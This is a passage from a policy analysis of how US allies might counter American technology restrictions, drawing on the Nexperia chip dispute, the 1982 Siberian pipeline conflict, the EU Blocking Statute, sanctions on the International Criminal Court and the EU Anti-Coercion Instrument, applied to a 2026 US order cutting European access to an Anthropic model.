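The solution came from the talks between Trump and Xi. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025), Karremans said that China and the United States had "informed" the Netherlands about their deal, under which China would let exports resume. He suspended his order on 19 November and called it "a constructive step". The Netherlands had been protecting a company on its own soil, but two larger countries settled the supply crisis mostly without it.

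China did not get everything it wanted, because the court's measures stayed in place when Karremans suspended his order, and Wingtech has still not regained control. On 11 November 2026 the court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors, with fines of up to €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). An independent court could resist pressure that a minister could not, partly because carmakers could not lobby it. This could be instructive for an ally that wanted to make its retaliation more credible, although courts can't impose an embargo on their own initiative.

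The export stop also split the company in two, and each half has spent the past year replacing what the other supplied. The European side no longer has access to the Dongguan plant, so it is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said it had gained customers who wanted chips made without China (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026). The Chinese side lost its European wafers and turned to domestic ones. It reached mass production in less than eleven months, according to Zhang Jie's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily. Even if both sides are exaggerating somewhat, each will probably have less power over the other in a second dispute.

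### Why China's threat worked on Washington

China's restrictions caused shortages within about a month because factories use up magnets and simple chips every day and keep small stocks. The June order against Anthropic lasted eighteen days. In that time, a restriction on magnets might have begun to worry American companies, but a halt to ASML's deliveries would not have.

The United States also had few substitutes. It could mine rare earths but had hardly any plants to separate the heavier ones and turn them into magnets. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guarantee it a minimum price, but the company's large new magnet factory was not due to open until 2028. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, warned that renewed Chinese controls could stop production of goods from smartphones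 to F-35 fighters. The threat of new controls will weaken as more plants open, so China has reason to seek lasting concessions soon.

China could withstand a long dispute as well. American tariffs on its goods reached 145 per cent in April 2025, and China responded with its own tariffs and export controls. Chinese exporters lost sales, but they could not easily challenge the government in court or vote it out. Beijing also expected more disputes with Washington, and Drezner's theory predicts that a government in that position will resist even when resisting is expensive.

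Finally, China does not rely on American protection. Washington could threaten Chinese trade, but it had no troops to withdraw from China and no arms deliveries to delay. Counter-retaliation (R) was therefore limited to economic damage, which China had already shown it could bear.

Allies differ most from China on this last point. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and most European countries rely on the United States for part of their defence, so an economic dispute could put their security at risk. They are also less able to tolerate escalation, because companies and voters can force their governments to back down. But some allies supply products that the United States would miss quickly and could not soon replace, the best examples being South Korean memory chips and Taiwanese processors.

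The Affiliates Rule also suggests that retaliation can sometimes change a security measure. Commerce had presented the rule as necessary for national security, then suspended it for more than a year to keep the truce. Commerce may have valued the rule less than it had implied. An ally can't tell in advance how firmly Washington will defend a given restriction, but Washington may be willing to bargain even over one it has justified on security grounds.

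### South Korean memory

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it running. In 2025 the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung made roughly four-fifths of the world's supply, and the American company Micron made nearly all the rest. Nvidia can't finish its processors without HBM, so a halt to Korean exports would hurt much sooner than a halt to exports of lithography machines.

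If chipmakers hold enough HBM to replace two months of Korean deliveries, a six-month halt in South Korea's exports would leave them with a fifth of the memory they need for the last four months. They would lose roughly 3.2 months of production, or 27 per cent of a year's new AI processors. A six-month halt at ASML would remove 11 to 18 per cent of a year's processors, and only after a year. Some of the production lost in the Korean case would only be delayed, because SK Hynix and Samsung could keep making memory and ship it later.

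The memory mostly goes to Taiwan, where TSMC and its partners join it to the processor, so a ban on exports to the United States would miss most of it. South Korea would have to stop sales to Taiwan too, as the Netherlands would with ASML's machines. Doing so would also deprive South Korean companies of the Nvidia processors they have ordered.

Washington can't replace Korean memory quickly. Before 2026 began, Micron had already sold all the HBM it could make that year, and it makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. Its new factory in Idaho was due to produce its first wafers in 2027. SK Hynix is building an HBM packaging plant in Indiana and planned to open it in 2028, but the plant won't help much in a dispute if it needs memory chips from South Korea.

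South Korea would still find the threat hard to carry out. SK Hynix earns more than half its revenue from American customers. Both Korean companies also run large memory factories in China, which need American tools. In 2025 the US Commerce Department replaced their standing permission to receive these tools with one-year approvals, so it can now put pressure on them by letting an approval expire. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, which also relies on American nuclear weapons to deter North Korea. The intelligence-sharing dispute of 2019 suggests that Seoul would give way if Washington linked the supply of memory chips to defence.

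Seoul does not appear to have publicly threatened to withhold memory chips in 2025 or 2026. It has instead sought AI processors through commercial deals. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 processors to the South Korean government and companies including Samsung and SK Group. Nvidia's need for Korean memory may have helped these buyers secure the deal, but the US Commerce Department can still block the sales by refusing an export licence.

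### Taiwanese fabrication

TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced processors, mostly in Taiwan. A halt in Taiwan would reduce the supply of new AI processors more than a halt in South Korea would, because no other company could take over TSMC's work. A chip designed for TSMC's process also needs substantial redesign before Samsung or Intel can make it.

American alternatives are further advanced for processors than for memory. TSMC began large-scale production in Arizona in late 2024 and made its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell processors there in October 2025, although the wafers then still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona and expects eventually to make about 30 per cent of its most advanced chips there. Those factories would remain under American jurisdiction in a dispute but would still need engineers and materials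 from Taiwan.

Taiwan has more to lose from a confrontation than any other supplier to American AI. About three-quarters of TSMC's revenue comes from North American customers. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States is Taiwan's main military supporter, but that support already looked uncertain in September 2025, when the Trump administration reportedly declined to approve a military aid package worth more than $400 million. Withholding chips would weaken one of Washington's main reasons to defend Taiwan.

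So far the pressure over supply has come from Washington. In September 2025 Lutnick proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs, and said this would make it easier to defend the island. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, rejected the proposal. But in January 2026 Taiwan agreed to a deal under which its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States and Washington would cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods from 20 to 15 per cent. Taiwan received no public guarantee of access to frontier models, and each new factory in Arizona will make a Taiwanese threat to withhold chips less effective.

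Taiwan has not ruled out restricting chip exports in other disputes. Its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said in November 2025 that export curbs were "among the options under assessment", according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025). But Taiwan dropped its restriction on South Africa after two days, when only $4 million of trade was at stake. American officials would have little reason to expect Taiwan to hold out against the United States, its main source of weapons.

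## Ordering companies to disobey: the 1982 pipeline dispute and blocking statutes

An ally that would be hurt too much by withholding its own products can instead order its companies to ignore an American restriction. European governments did this in 1982, when Washington tried to stop their companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and Washington gave way within five months. The EU later adopted a permanent blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to comply with specified foreign laws. The statute has achieved much less, and such a law would do little for an ally that lost access to an American AI model, because most of the companies it can command don't have the model.

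### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European banks lent much of the money, and European companies sold the pipes, turbines and compressors. The Reagan administration feared that the project would earn Moscow hard currency and make Europe dependent on Soviet gas. In *Gas Pipeline* (1982), the European Community replied that Siberian gas would meet less than 4 per cent of its energy needs even at full flow in 1990.

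After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan blamed Moscow and, from 30 December, barred American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the ban kept General Electric from exporting patented rotors for the compressors that European companies were to supply for the pipeline. But General Electric had already shipped some of the rotors, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique had a licence to make them itself, so a ban on American exporters could delay the pipeline but not stop it.

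On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to companies abroad. It now covered foreign subsidiaries of American companies. It also covered foreign products based on American technical data if the manufacturer paid royalties to an American company or had agreed by contract to follow US export rules. Today's foreign direct product rule builds on an early version of this reasoning. The ban applied even to contracts that European companies were already carrying out.

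The European Community sent Washington a legal protest on 12 August. Its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) argued that a state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do elsewhere, and that the June rules did neither. The Community considered a company registered in France to be French even if Americans owned it. It also rejected the idea that American technology stayed American wherever it went: "Goods and technology do not have any nationality". It noted that the United States had its own law to protect American companies from foreign boycotts.

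One of the European Community's arguments would be much harder to make today. Reagan had used the foreign policy part of US export law, so the Community could say that Washington did not claim to be protecting national security. Lutnick did claim to be protecting it in June 2026. His order was also addressed to an American company about a service it ran itself, so an ally would have had more trouble calling it extraterritorial.

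### How European governments answered

The protest did not help companies that had to choose between a Soviet contract and an American penalty, so governments began giving them orders.

Britain already had the Protection of Trading Interests Act, passed in 1980 mainly to resist American antitrust cases. Under the Act, ministers first identified a foreign measure that threatened British trade, and could then forbid particular companies to comply with it. They took the first step in an order made on 30 June. The trade minister, Peter Rees, told the Commons that he had informed the US commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, of the order (Hansard, 1982). In a written answer, he called it "an essential legal preliminary" and said it was not meant to release companies from their contracts (Hansard, 1982). On 2 August the government forbade four companies to obey the American rules, including John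 Brown Engineering, which was building turbines in Scotland for the pipeline.

France went further and ordered a company to deliver. Dresser France, a subsidiary of the Texan company Dresser Industries, had been making compressors for the pipeline until its parent told it to stop. On 23 August the French government requisitioned the subsidiary's services, which made refusal a criminal offence. Three days later a Soviet ship left Le Havre with three finished compressors.

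The Commerce Department responded the same day by barring Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, the French company that had ordered the compressors, from receiving American goods and technology. Dresser also cut off its French subsidiary's access to a computer in Pittsburgh that held technical data the subsidiary used. The French government could not restore that access, although it could make the subsidiary load the compressors in its factory.

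Italian, British and West German companies shipped equipment too, and Commerce imposed similar denial orders on them. But it soon limited the orders to oil and gas equipment. A complete ban would have taken more business away from American suppliers and probably angered European governments further.

The Netherlands had issued no blocking order, but a Dutch court achieved much the same effect by enforcing a private contract. A French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, from Sensor Nederland for delivery to the Soviet Union. Sensor, which had an American parent, refused to deliver them because of the embargo. On 17 September the president of the district court in The Hague ruled that Sensor was a Dutch company and that international law gave the United States no authority over the sale. He ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones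 or pay 10,000 guilders a day.

### Why Reagan lifted the controls

Reagan ended the pipeline controls on 13 November and announced that the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union. He said they would tighten controls on strategic technology, review the credit they gave Moscow, and sign no new Soviet gas contracts while they studied other sources of energy. France said the same day that it was not a party to any such agreement.

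European defiance mattered because it defeated the purpose of extending the ban, which was to keep equipment from the Soviet Union. European companies were delivering the equipment anyway, so every further denial order punished an ally without stopping deliveries. In the terms of the earlier inequality, the European governments' orders to disobey mainly reduced B, what Washington gained from the restriction, and did little to raise C, the harm to the United States.

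American companies were losing business as well. General Electric lost rotor sales worth about $175 million. Caterpillar, which had its headquarters in the district of House Republican leader Robert Michel, lost an order for pipe-laying machines to its Japanese rival Komatsu. In late September the House came within three votes of ending the controls. These losses had begun with the first ban, before any ally had defied Washington, so Europe's defiance doesn't fully explain the pressure they created.

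The administration was divided too. Secretary of State Alexander Haig had opposed extending the ban and announced his resignation a week after Reagan extended it. His successor, George Shultz, wanted to trade the controls for an agreement while they still gave Washington leverage. Henry Reuss, who chaired the Joint Economic Committee's hearing *Soviet pipeline sanctions* (1982), saw no clear basis for the controls in law or trade policy and no criteria for lifting them. The administration had also continued to let American farmers sell grain to Moscow. An article in Riddle, a journal on Russian affairs, argues that this kind of reluctance to bear the costs of sanctions damaged American credibility.

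The agreement gave Reagan a way to retreat without admitting it. Shultz had discussed the dispute with the allies at a NATO foreign ministers' meeting in Canada in early October. The ministers all wanted to end the dispute quickly and avoid another, according to Hansard's *Siberian pipeline project* (1982). The allies conceded little, since they had already signed the pipeline contracts. The agreement probably determined when and how Washington backed down more than whether it would.

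It is unclear whether any of these causes would have been enough alone. But if European companies had complied, the controls would have delayed the pipeline, and Shultz would have had much less reason to give them up. Allied defiance was therefore probably necessary, and it is the best historical evidence that disobedience can get an American restriction lifted.

Europe's position was unusually strong. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy resisted together, and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was one of Reagan's closest allies. Washington also needed several of these governments to accept American nuclear missiles in 1983, so extending the dispute to defence was risky. Most importantly, European factories already had the equipment or could make it.

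### What the EU Blocking Statute requires

The EU adopted its Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, on 22 November 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It applies only to foreign laws listed in its annex. For those laws it does four main things:

- It forbids EU companies to comply, whether actively or by deliberate omission, and whether directly or through a subsidiary or intermediary.
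- It stops EU courts and authorities from recognising or enforcing foreign judgments based on those laws.
- It lets companies recover their losses from whoever caused them, if necessary by having a court seize and sell that party's assets in the EU. Lawyers call this a clawback.
- It requires companies to tell the European Commission within 30 days if the foreign laws affect their interests.

A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if disobedience would seriously damage its own interests or those of the EU. National governments set the penalties. In Germany, the maximum fine is €500,000.

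The statute covers an American company's subsidiary if it is incorporated in the EU, but not a branch office, which is legally part of the American parent. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation that wants the EU to use the statute, accepts in its legal brief *Defending Justice* (2025) that governments have applied it rarely and in different ways.

A law that only forbids companies to comply with an embargo also leaves a large gap, because it does not require them to keep trading. In 2001 the Justice Department was prosecuting executives of an American chemicals company over its foreign subsidiaries' sales to Cuba. The defendants argued that Canadian, British and European blocking laws had compelled the sales. In United States v. Brodie, a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected that argument because the laws forbade the company to obey the American embargo but left it free to stop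 selling to Cuba for business reasons. The ruling makes the French method of 1982 look better, because France had ordered Dresser France to deliver, but the Commerce Department still punished the company.

### Cuba, 1996 to 2019

Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act in March 1996, after Cuba shot down two civilian aircraft flown by a Cuban-American group. Title III let Americans sue foreign companies that used property Cuba had confiscated from them. Title IV barred the executives of such companies, and their families, from entering the United States. But the president could suspend the right to sue for six months at a time.

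The EU complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May. In November, the same week it adopted the Blocking Statute, it obtained a panel to hear the case. Washington said the panel had no authority because the act concerned national security. Both sides had reasons to avoid a ruling. A ruling against the United States might turn Congress against the WTO, which was less than two years old, while a ruling in its favor would let any country defend a trade barrier as a security measure.

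In April 1997 the EU suspended its case in return for a promise that President Bill Clinton would keep suspending the lawsuits. In a fuller understanding reached in London on 18 May 1998, the administration promised to ask Congress for power to waive the visa bans, and the EU promised to discourage investment in illegally expropriated property. Washington also waived sanctions on the French oil company Total and its Russian and Malaysian partners, which were investing $2 billion in an Iranian gas field. Congress never granted the power to waive the visa bans, but successive presidents suspended the lawsuits for more than twenty years.

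The statute probably played only a small part in this. Clinton had first suspended the lawsuits in July 1996, four months before the EU adopted the statute. He had signed the act in an election year and seemed reluctant to enforce Title III against allies. The WTO case gave him another reason to hold back. Because the lawsuits never began, few European companies had to decide whether American courts or European fines were the greater risk.

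The few conflicts involved small amounts of business. In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary withdrew Cuban-made pyjamas from sale, then put them back after the Canadian government began investigating whether it had broken Canada's own blocking law. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about a hundred Cubans because an American investor was buying it. Austria opened proceedings under the EU statute, which put pressure on the bank to reverse its decision. BAWAG restored the accounts after Washington gave it an exemption, without which it would have risked American penalties.

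President Donald Trump ended the suspension in May 2019. Americans have since brought dozens of cases, some against European companies. The EU condemned the decision and pointed to the clawback, which lets a European defendant sue the claimant in a European court. The clawback is useful against a claimant with assets in Europe, but it could not stop an American judge from hearing the case, and it did not persuade Trump to restore the suspension.

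### Iran, 2018 to 2023

The much harder test came after Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He restored secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with Iran even when no American person, product or bank is involved. A company that kept trading with Iran risked losing access to American customers and the dollar. France, Germany and Britain asked Washington to exempt their companies, but it refused. The Commission added the Iran sanctions to the blocking statute's annex, effective 7 August.

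Total had already explained why this would not keep it in Iran. It had spent less than €40 million on another project it was leading in the same gas field. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of Total's financing, American investors held over 30 per cent of its shares, and it had more than $10 billion of assets in the United States. It said in May that it would leave unless the United States granted it a waiver, and by late August it had gone. Other large European companies, including Siemens, Peugeot and Maersk, withdrew or cut back. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected several Iranian banks in November, although it too had to follow EU law.

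France, Germany and Britain then tried to make American banks unnecessary. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a company in Paris that would match imports with exports so that no money had to cross the Iranian border. If a German company sold medicine to Iran and a French company bought Iranian pistachios, the French buyer would pay the German seller through INSTEX. In Iran, the medicine buyer would pay the pistachio seller through an Iranian counterpart to INSTEX.

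INSTEX completed one known transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020. US sanctions exempted medical goods, so even this trade did not defy Washington. The European shareholders closed the company in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing further deals. Iran may have deserved some of the blame, but the basic problem was that INSTEX could not protect its customers from US sanctions. An oil company that used it in place of a bank would still have risked its American business.

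The most important court case began in November 2018, when a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom cancelled its contracts for telephone lines with the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The bank sued, and the German court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2021 that the statute applies even if no American official has told the company to act. A company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying a US law listed in the statute, it has to prove that it had another reason. If it can't, a court can annul the cancellation, unless doing so would cause the company disproportionate losses. The court may also consider whether the company asked the Commission for permission to comply with the US law.

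The ruling made the statute easier for customers to enforce, but the penalties remained tiny beside what a company could lose in America. Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue of roughly €76 billion in the United States. If a tenth of that half was profit, its American profit was about €3.8 billion a year. Even if Germany was sure to fine the company €500,000, the fine would cost it less than a 1 in 7,500 chance of losing one year's American profit. Obeying Washington was therefore cheaper under almost any realistic estimate of the risk. The exception for disproportionate losses, if a court applied it, would also favour the companies with the largest American businesses.

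The European Commission has sometimes let companies comply with US sanctions. It gave permission to Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for investors and had frozen dividends owed to an Iranian-controlled shareholder. The shareholder challenged the decision, and the EU's General Court upheld it in 2023.

The Cuban and Iranian cases had different outcomes mainly because Europe needed cooperation from different people. Over Cuba, it needed one president to renew a suspension he already favoured. Trump wanted the Iran sanctions to hurt, so Europe needed hundreds of companies to risk their American business, and it had no reward or penalty large enough to match that risk.

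### The sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague is now testing the statute in a dispute involving American technology. In February 2025 Trump ordered sanctions on people who helped the court investigate the United States or its allies, particularly Israel. The first target was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who had sought an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

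Khan then lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez 2026) recounts that Microsoft told the British Parliament the court had decided to disconnect him. Microsoft later corrected the testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose all Microsoft service. If those reports are right, the court did disconnect Khan, but only under threat. Chavez concludes that a single American sanction put the whole court's email at risk.

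On 9 October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The sanctions-law blog Mr. Sanctions reports in *October 9, 2026* (2026) that the designation freezes the court's property in the United States or under the control of Americans, and that the United States had previously sanctioned 17 people under the same order. The Treasury also issued four licences, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). One allows the transactions needed to keep the court running for 180 days, until early April 2027. The State Department said this would give the court's member countries time to make "meaningful progress" on American concerns. Washington is therefore using the court's dependence to extract a concession, and a counter-threat is most likely to change restrictions imposed for that purpose.

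Another licence covers telecommunications and enterprise software, according to a second post by Mr. Sanctions (2026). A Dutch newspaper report, relayed by Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), found that it has no end date. Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026), a brief Russian news item, reported in September that Microsoft had stopped working with the court. If Microsoft did leave, it gave up a customer that US law now expressly lets it serve. Vedomosti's claim needs better confirmation, since Microsoft's earlier account of its role turned out to be wrong.

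The court remains vulnerable even with the licence. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher, explains in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026) that Washington can withdraw a licence at any time and that companies around the world will already be looking for ways to drop the court. He cites a court official's estimate that more than 90 per cent of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025.

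### Whether the EU will protect the court

European governments have been asking for the blocking statute to be applied since the first US sanctions on ICC judges. Belgium and Slovenia asked in June 2025, but the Commission decided to monitor the effects first, according to Gulf Today's *EU urged to activate laws to block US sanctions against ICC judges* (2025). Spain and Slovenia asked again in May 2026, Eunews (2026) reported.

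After the United States designated the court itself, the chairs of five European Parliament bodies added to the calls for the Commission to act, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026). The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warned that European banks, technology companies and insurers could face secondary sanctions for serving the court. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to act before the 180-day licence expires.

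The Commission could add the sanctions to the annex quickly by its own standards. Duval (2026) points out in *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* that it can do this by a delegated act, which the Council and Parliament can object to but don't need to approve. Duval also thinks the statute could work better here than it did over Iran, because a company that supplies the court with meals or electricity has far less to lose in the United States than a bank.

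Sexton is more sceptical. He expects that most EU companies would accept a European fine rather than lose access to the American financial system. He and Duval are describing different suppliers, and both are probably right. But the court could find another caterer fairly easily, whereas its banks and software suppliers are harder to replace and have the most to lose in America. The Atlantic Council's *Could the EU 'blocking statute' protect the ICC from US sanctions?* (2025) had already warned that the court could barely operate if Dutch banks suspended its accounts.

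Governments could make some suppliers more willing to continue service by promising to cover their losses. Sexton recommends that the Netherlands guarantee to protect Dutch-based companies that continue to serve the court. A government could afford to do this for a local contractor but hardly for an international bank.

The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the statute a last resort in September, according to The Hague Insider's *EU blocking statute may be used to shield ICC from Trump sanctions* (2026). The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, also called it a last resort on 9 November and said the EU had just under six months to find alternatives. EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026) adds that the Commission had discussed the statute with member states in October but had set no date for using it. Washington may also have to defend the sanctions at home. MLex's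 *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three International Criminal Court judges are suing to overturn the sanctions against them and the order behind those sanctions.

This hesitation is a bad sign for deterrence. The court is on EU territory, several member states have asked the EU to use the statute, and the Commission can do so without a vote. If the EU still holds back, American officials will have little reason to expect it to use the statute over access to an AI model. The EU may be waiting because it expects the statute to fail, and a public failure could damage its credibility more than delay does.

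### Why the statute fits AI access poorly

In the pipeline dispute, European companies wanted to deliver equipment they had in their own factories, and governments gave them legal justification to do so. When Washington cuts off a frontier model, the company that would have to defy the order is American. Anthropic keeps the weights of its models on servers it controls, and the Blocking Statute does not apply to a company incorporated in the United States. A French bank that has lost access to Fable can't restore it by disobeying the order, because the order applies only to its supplier.

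Chavez explains that a sanctions order overrides any contrary promise in a contract. A provider's pledge to resist can therefore slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but can't prevent it. European ownership helps only partly, because a European service may still use American chips, software, models and updates.

The statute is also slow to amend. The Commission adopted its Iran amendment on 6 June 2018, and it took effect two months later, after the Council and Parliament had had time to object. If the Commission had responded to Lutnick's order on the day it arrived, 12 June 2026, and followed the same timetable, the statute would have covered the order from mid-August, about six weeks after Fable 5 came back. The Council and Parliament could have shortened the wait by saying early that they would not object, but hardly to the eighteen days between the order and Fable 5's return.

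The Commission could avoid the delay by listing the relevant American rules in advance, but it would have to choose them carefully. The Export Administration Regulations also support controls on Russia and China that European governments want their companies to respect, so a listing would have to cover only the regulations' use against the EU, such as orders that withdraw a model from EU users who are not accused of anything. It could cover a secret letter such as Lutnick's, because the statute also applies to actions based on a listed law. A European company that received such a letter would still have to reveal it, and might fear American penalties for doing so.

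### Where an order to keep running could help

A European order could have more effect where a working system is already in Europe, in the hands of a company under European law.

American cloud companies and AI developers often sell to European customers through subsidiaries in countries such as Ireland. After the Bank Melli ruling, a customer could ask a court to annul a cancellation if the relevant American law was listed in the annex to the EU blocking statute. The subsidiary would have to prove that it had cancelled for a reason other than complying with that law. But winning the case would not restore the customer's access to the model if the American parent had disabled the subsidiary's access, as Dresser did with its computer in Pittsburgh. Chavez notes that American cloud providers generally control the accounts, updates, encryption and infrastructure that their services need.

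The customer might get compensation instead. The clawback could in principle reach a developer's European assets, although the developer would argue that Washington had caused the loss. The threat of such claims would give American companies a reason to lobby against a cut-off, but also to keep fewer assets in Europe or write contracts that exclude liability for government orders.

Some providers offer versions of their cloud that run without an outside connection, and Chavez mentions one from Google. If a European operator ran an American model on such a system, Washington could not disable it remotely. European authorities could then order the operator to keep the model running, and the statute would stop European courts from enforcing an American judgment against the operator. Dresser France was in a similar position with the three compressors it had already built.

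The model would gradually become outdated, because the developer could not update it. If the software needed a periodic licence check, it might stop working altogether. Washington could also deny the operator new American chips and software, as it denied Creusot-Loire American equipment. A company that hosted systems only for European governments could perhaps withstand this with public support, but a telecoms company with American customers probably could not.

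A contract can include step-in rights, which let a European company take over a service if the American provider has to stop. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use in that event. This could help an agency keep its email and documents running, provided the partner had already trained enough engineers. But Switzerland is outside the EU, so Brussels could not use the Blocking Statute to make a Swiss custodian hand over the code.

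For AI, the copy would have to include the model's weights, which developers guard closely and American officials worry will leak to China. A government that wanted step-in rights over a frontier model would therefore have to negotiate them before any cut-off, and convince both the developer and Washington that it could keep the weights secure. If the developer waited until a cut-off had begun to release the weights, the American order could forbid the release.

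Where such a copy did exist, the government would do better to follow the French example of 1982 and order the operator to keep specified hospitals and agencies connected than to rely on the Blocking Statute. If the operator were only banned from obeying Washington, it could still shut the model down and say that it had become too expensive. An order to maintain service would rule out that excuse, and the government could also promise to cover the operator's losses.

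Orders of this kind would be more useful against American rules that depend on European companies to carry them out. If Congress passed the MATCH Act, for example, the Dutch government could order ASML to keep servicing machines in China with engineers and parts already outside the United States. ASML would then have to choose, as Total did, which government to disobey. Defying Washington would put its American customers and its light-source factory in San Diego at risk.

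## Closing the European market to US companies

The EU cannot order Anthropic to keep serving European customers, but it can limit what American companies earn in Europe. The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows this, though the EU has not yet used it. The lost business could hurt American companies enough for Washington to notice. However, the EU can use the instrument only against measures meant to change European policy, and the full procedure can take more than a year. Europeans also rely every day on many of the services the EU would shut out.

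### How the pressure would work

If the EU restricts American companies' sales, those companies have a reason to ask Washington to restore Europe's access to AI. This could gain Europe supporters in American politics whom its diplomats could not win over.

US companies have a lot to lose. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. Meyers (2026), in *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?*, estimates that this market will be worth €200 billion by 2028, of which the three would take about €140 billion at their present share. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $102 billion, or 29 per cent of its revenue, in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024. Meta earned about $38 billion in Europe. Amazon's sales in Germany and Britain came to about $79 billion, but that includes its online shops. Microsoft earns almost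 half its revenue outside the United States and does not publish a European total.

Trade figures show the same imbalance. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* puts the American surplus in services trade with the EU at nearly $123 billion in 2023. According to Eurostat, the EU bought about €482 billion of services from the United States in 2024 and sold it about €334 billion. American statistics show a smaller gap, and part of the total is royalties that Irish subsidiaries of American companies pay to their parent companies. Sales that an American company makes through a European subsidiary don't count as exports.

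The companies might respond by asking Washington to punish the EU until the EU drops its restrictions. In December 2025 the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies over the EU's digital rules, and named SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral among the possible targets. An AI developer such as Anthropic or Google would lose European sales from both the American cut-off and the EU's response, so it would gain most if Washington lifted the cut-off. A company that lost only from the EU's response would have less reason to care which side gave way.

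### Which AI restrictions count as coercion

*Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), which created the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, defines economic coercion narrowly. The definition covers only cases where another country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. The measure must also interfere in their legitimate sovereign choices. The act can be a law, a decision or a public position.

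Lutnick's June order affected trade, because it stopped Anthropic from selling a service in Europe. But it made no demand on any European government, so it probably fell outside the definition. The Commission and the Council, which represents the member governments, must also consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, such as peace and security, and Lutnick had given a security reason for the order.

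| American action | Does it seek a change in EU policy? | Is it coercion under the regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Bars all foreigners from a model for security reasons | No | Probably not |
| Bars one country until it relaxes its digital rules | Yes | Probably |
| Admits only countries that copy American export controls | Yes, for a security purpose | Disputed |
| Bars all foreigners, then privately offers exemptions in return for trade concessions | Yes | Probably, if the EU can prove it |

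The EU would have most trouble with the two cases at the bottom. If Washington made access depend on European export controls, it would be demanding a change in the law but could argue that the change was needed to keep the technology from China. A private demand would be hard to prove, particularly if Commerce had used a confidential letter. The definition therefore gives Washington a reason to cite security publicly and make its demands privately.

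In June the Commission appealed to Washington without threatening it. It said American controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). A day later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as quoted in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also called for quick action to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

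### The timetable and the votes

The regulation sets a normal time limit for each step. If the Commission had opened a case on the day of Lutnick's order and every step had taken the full time, European measures would have begun fifteen months later.

| Step | Normal limit | Latest date for a case opened on 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission examines the American measure | 4 months | 12 October 2026 |
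| The Council decides whether it is coercion | 10 weeks | 21 December 2026 |
| The Commission seeks a settlement and assesses whether to respond | 6 months | 21 June 2027 |
| The response takes effect | 3 months | 21 September 2027 |

The Commission could move much faster, since the regulation sets no minimum time for any of these steps. In urgent cases it can also apply measures without first warning the other country.

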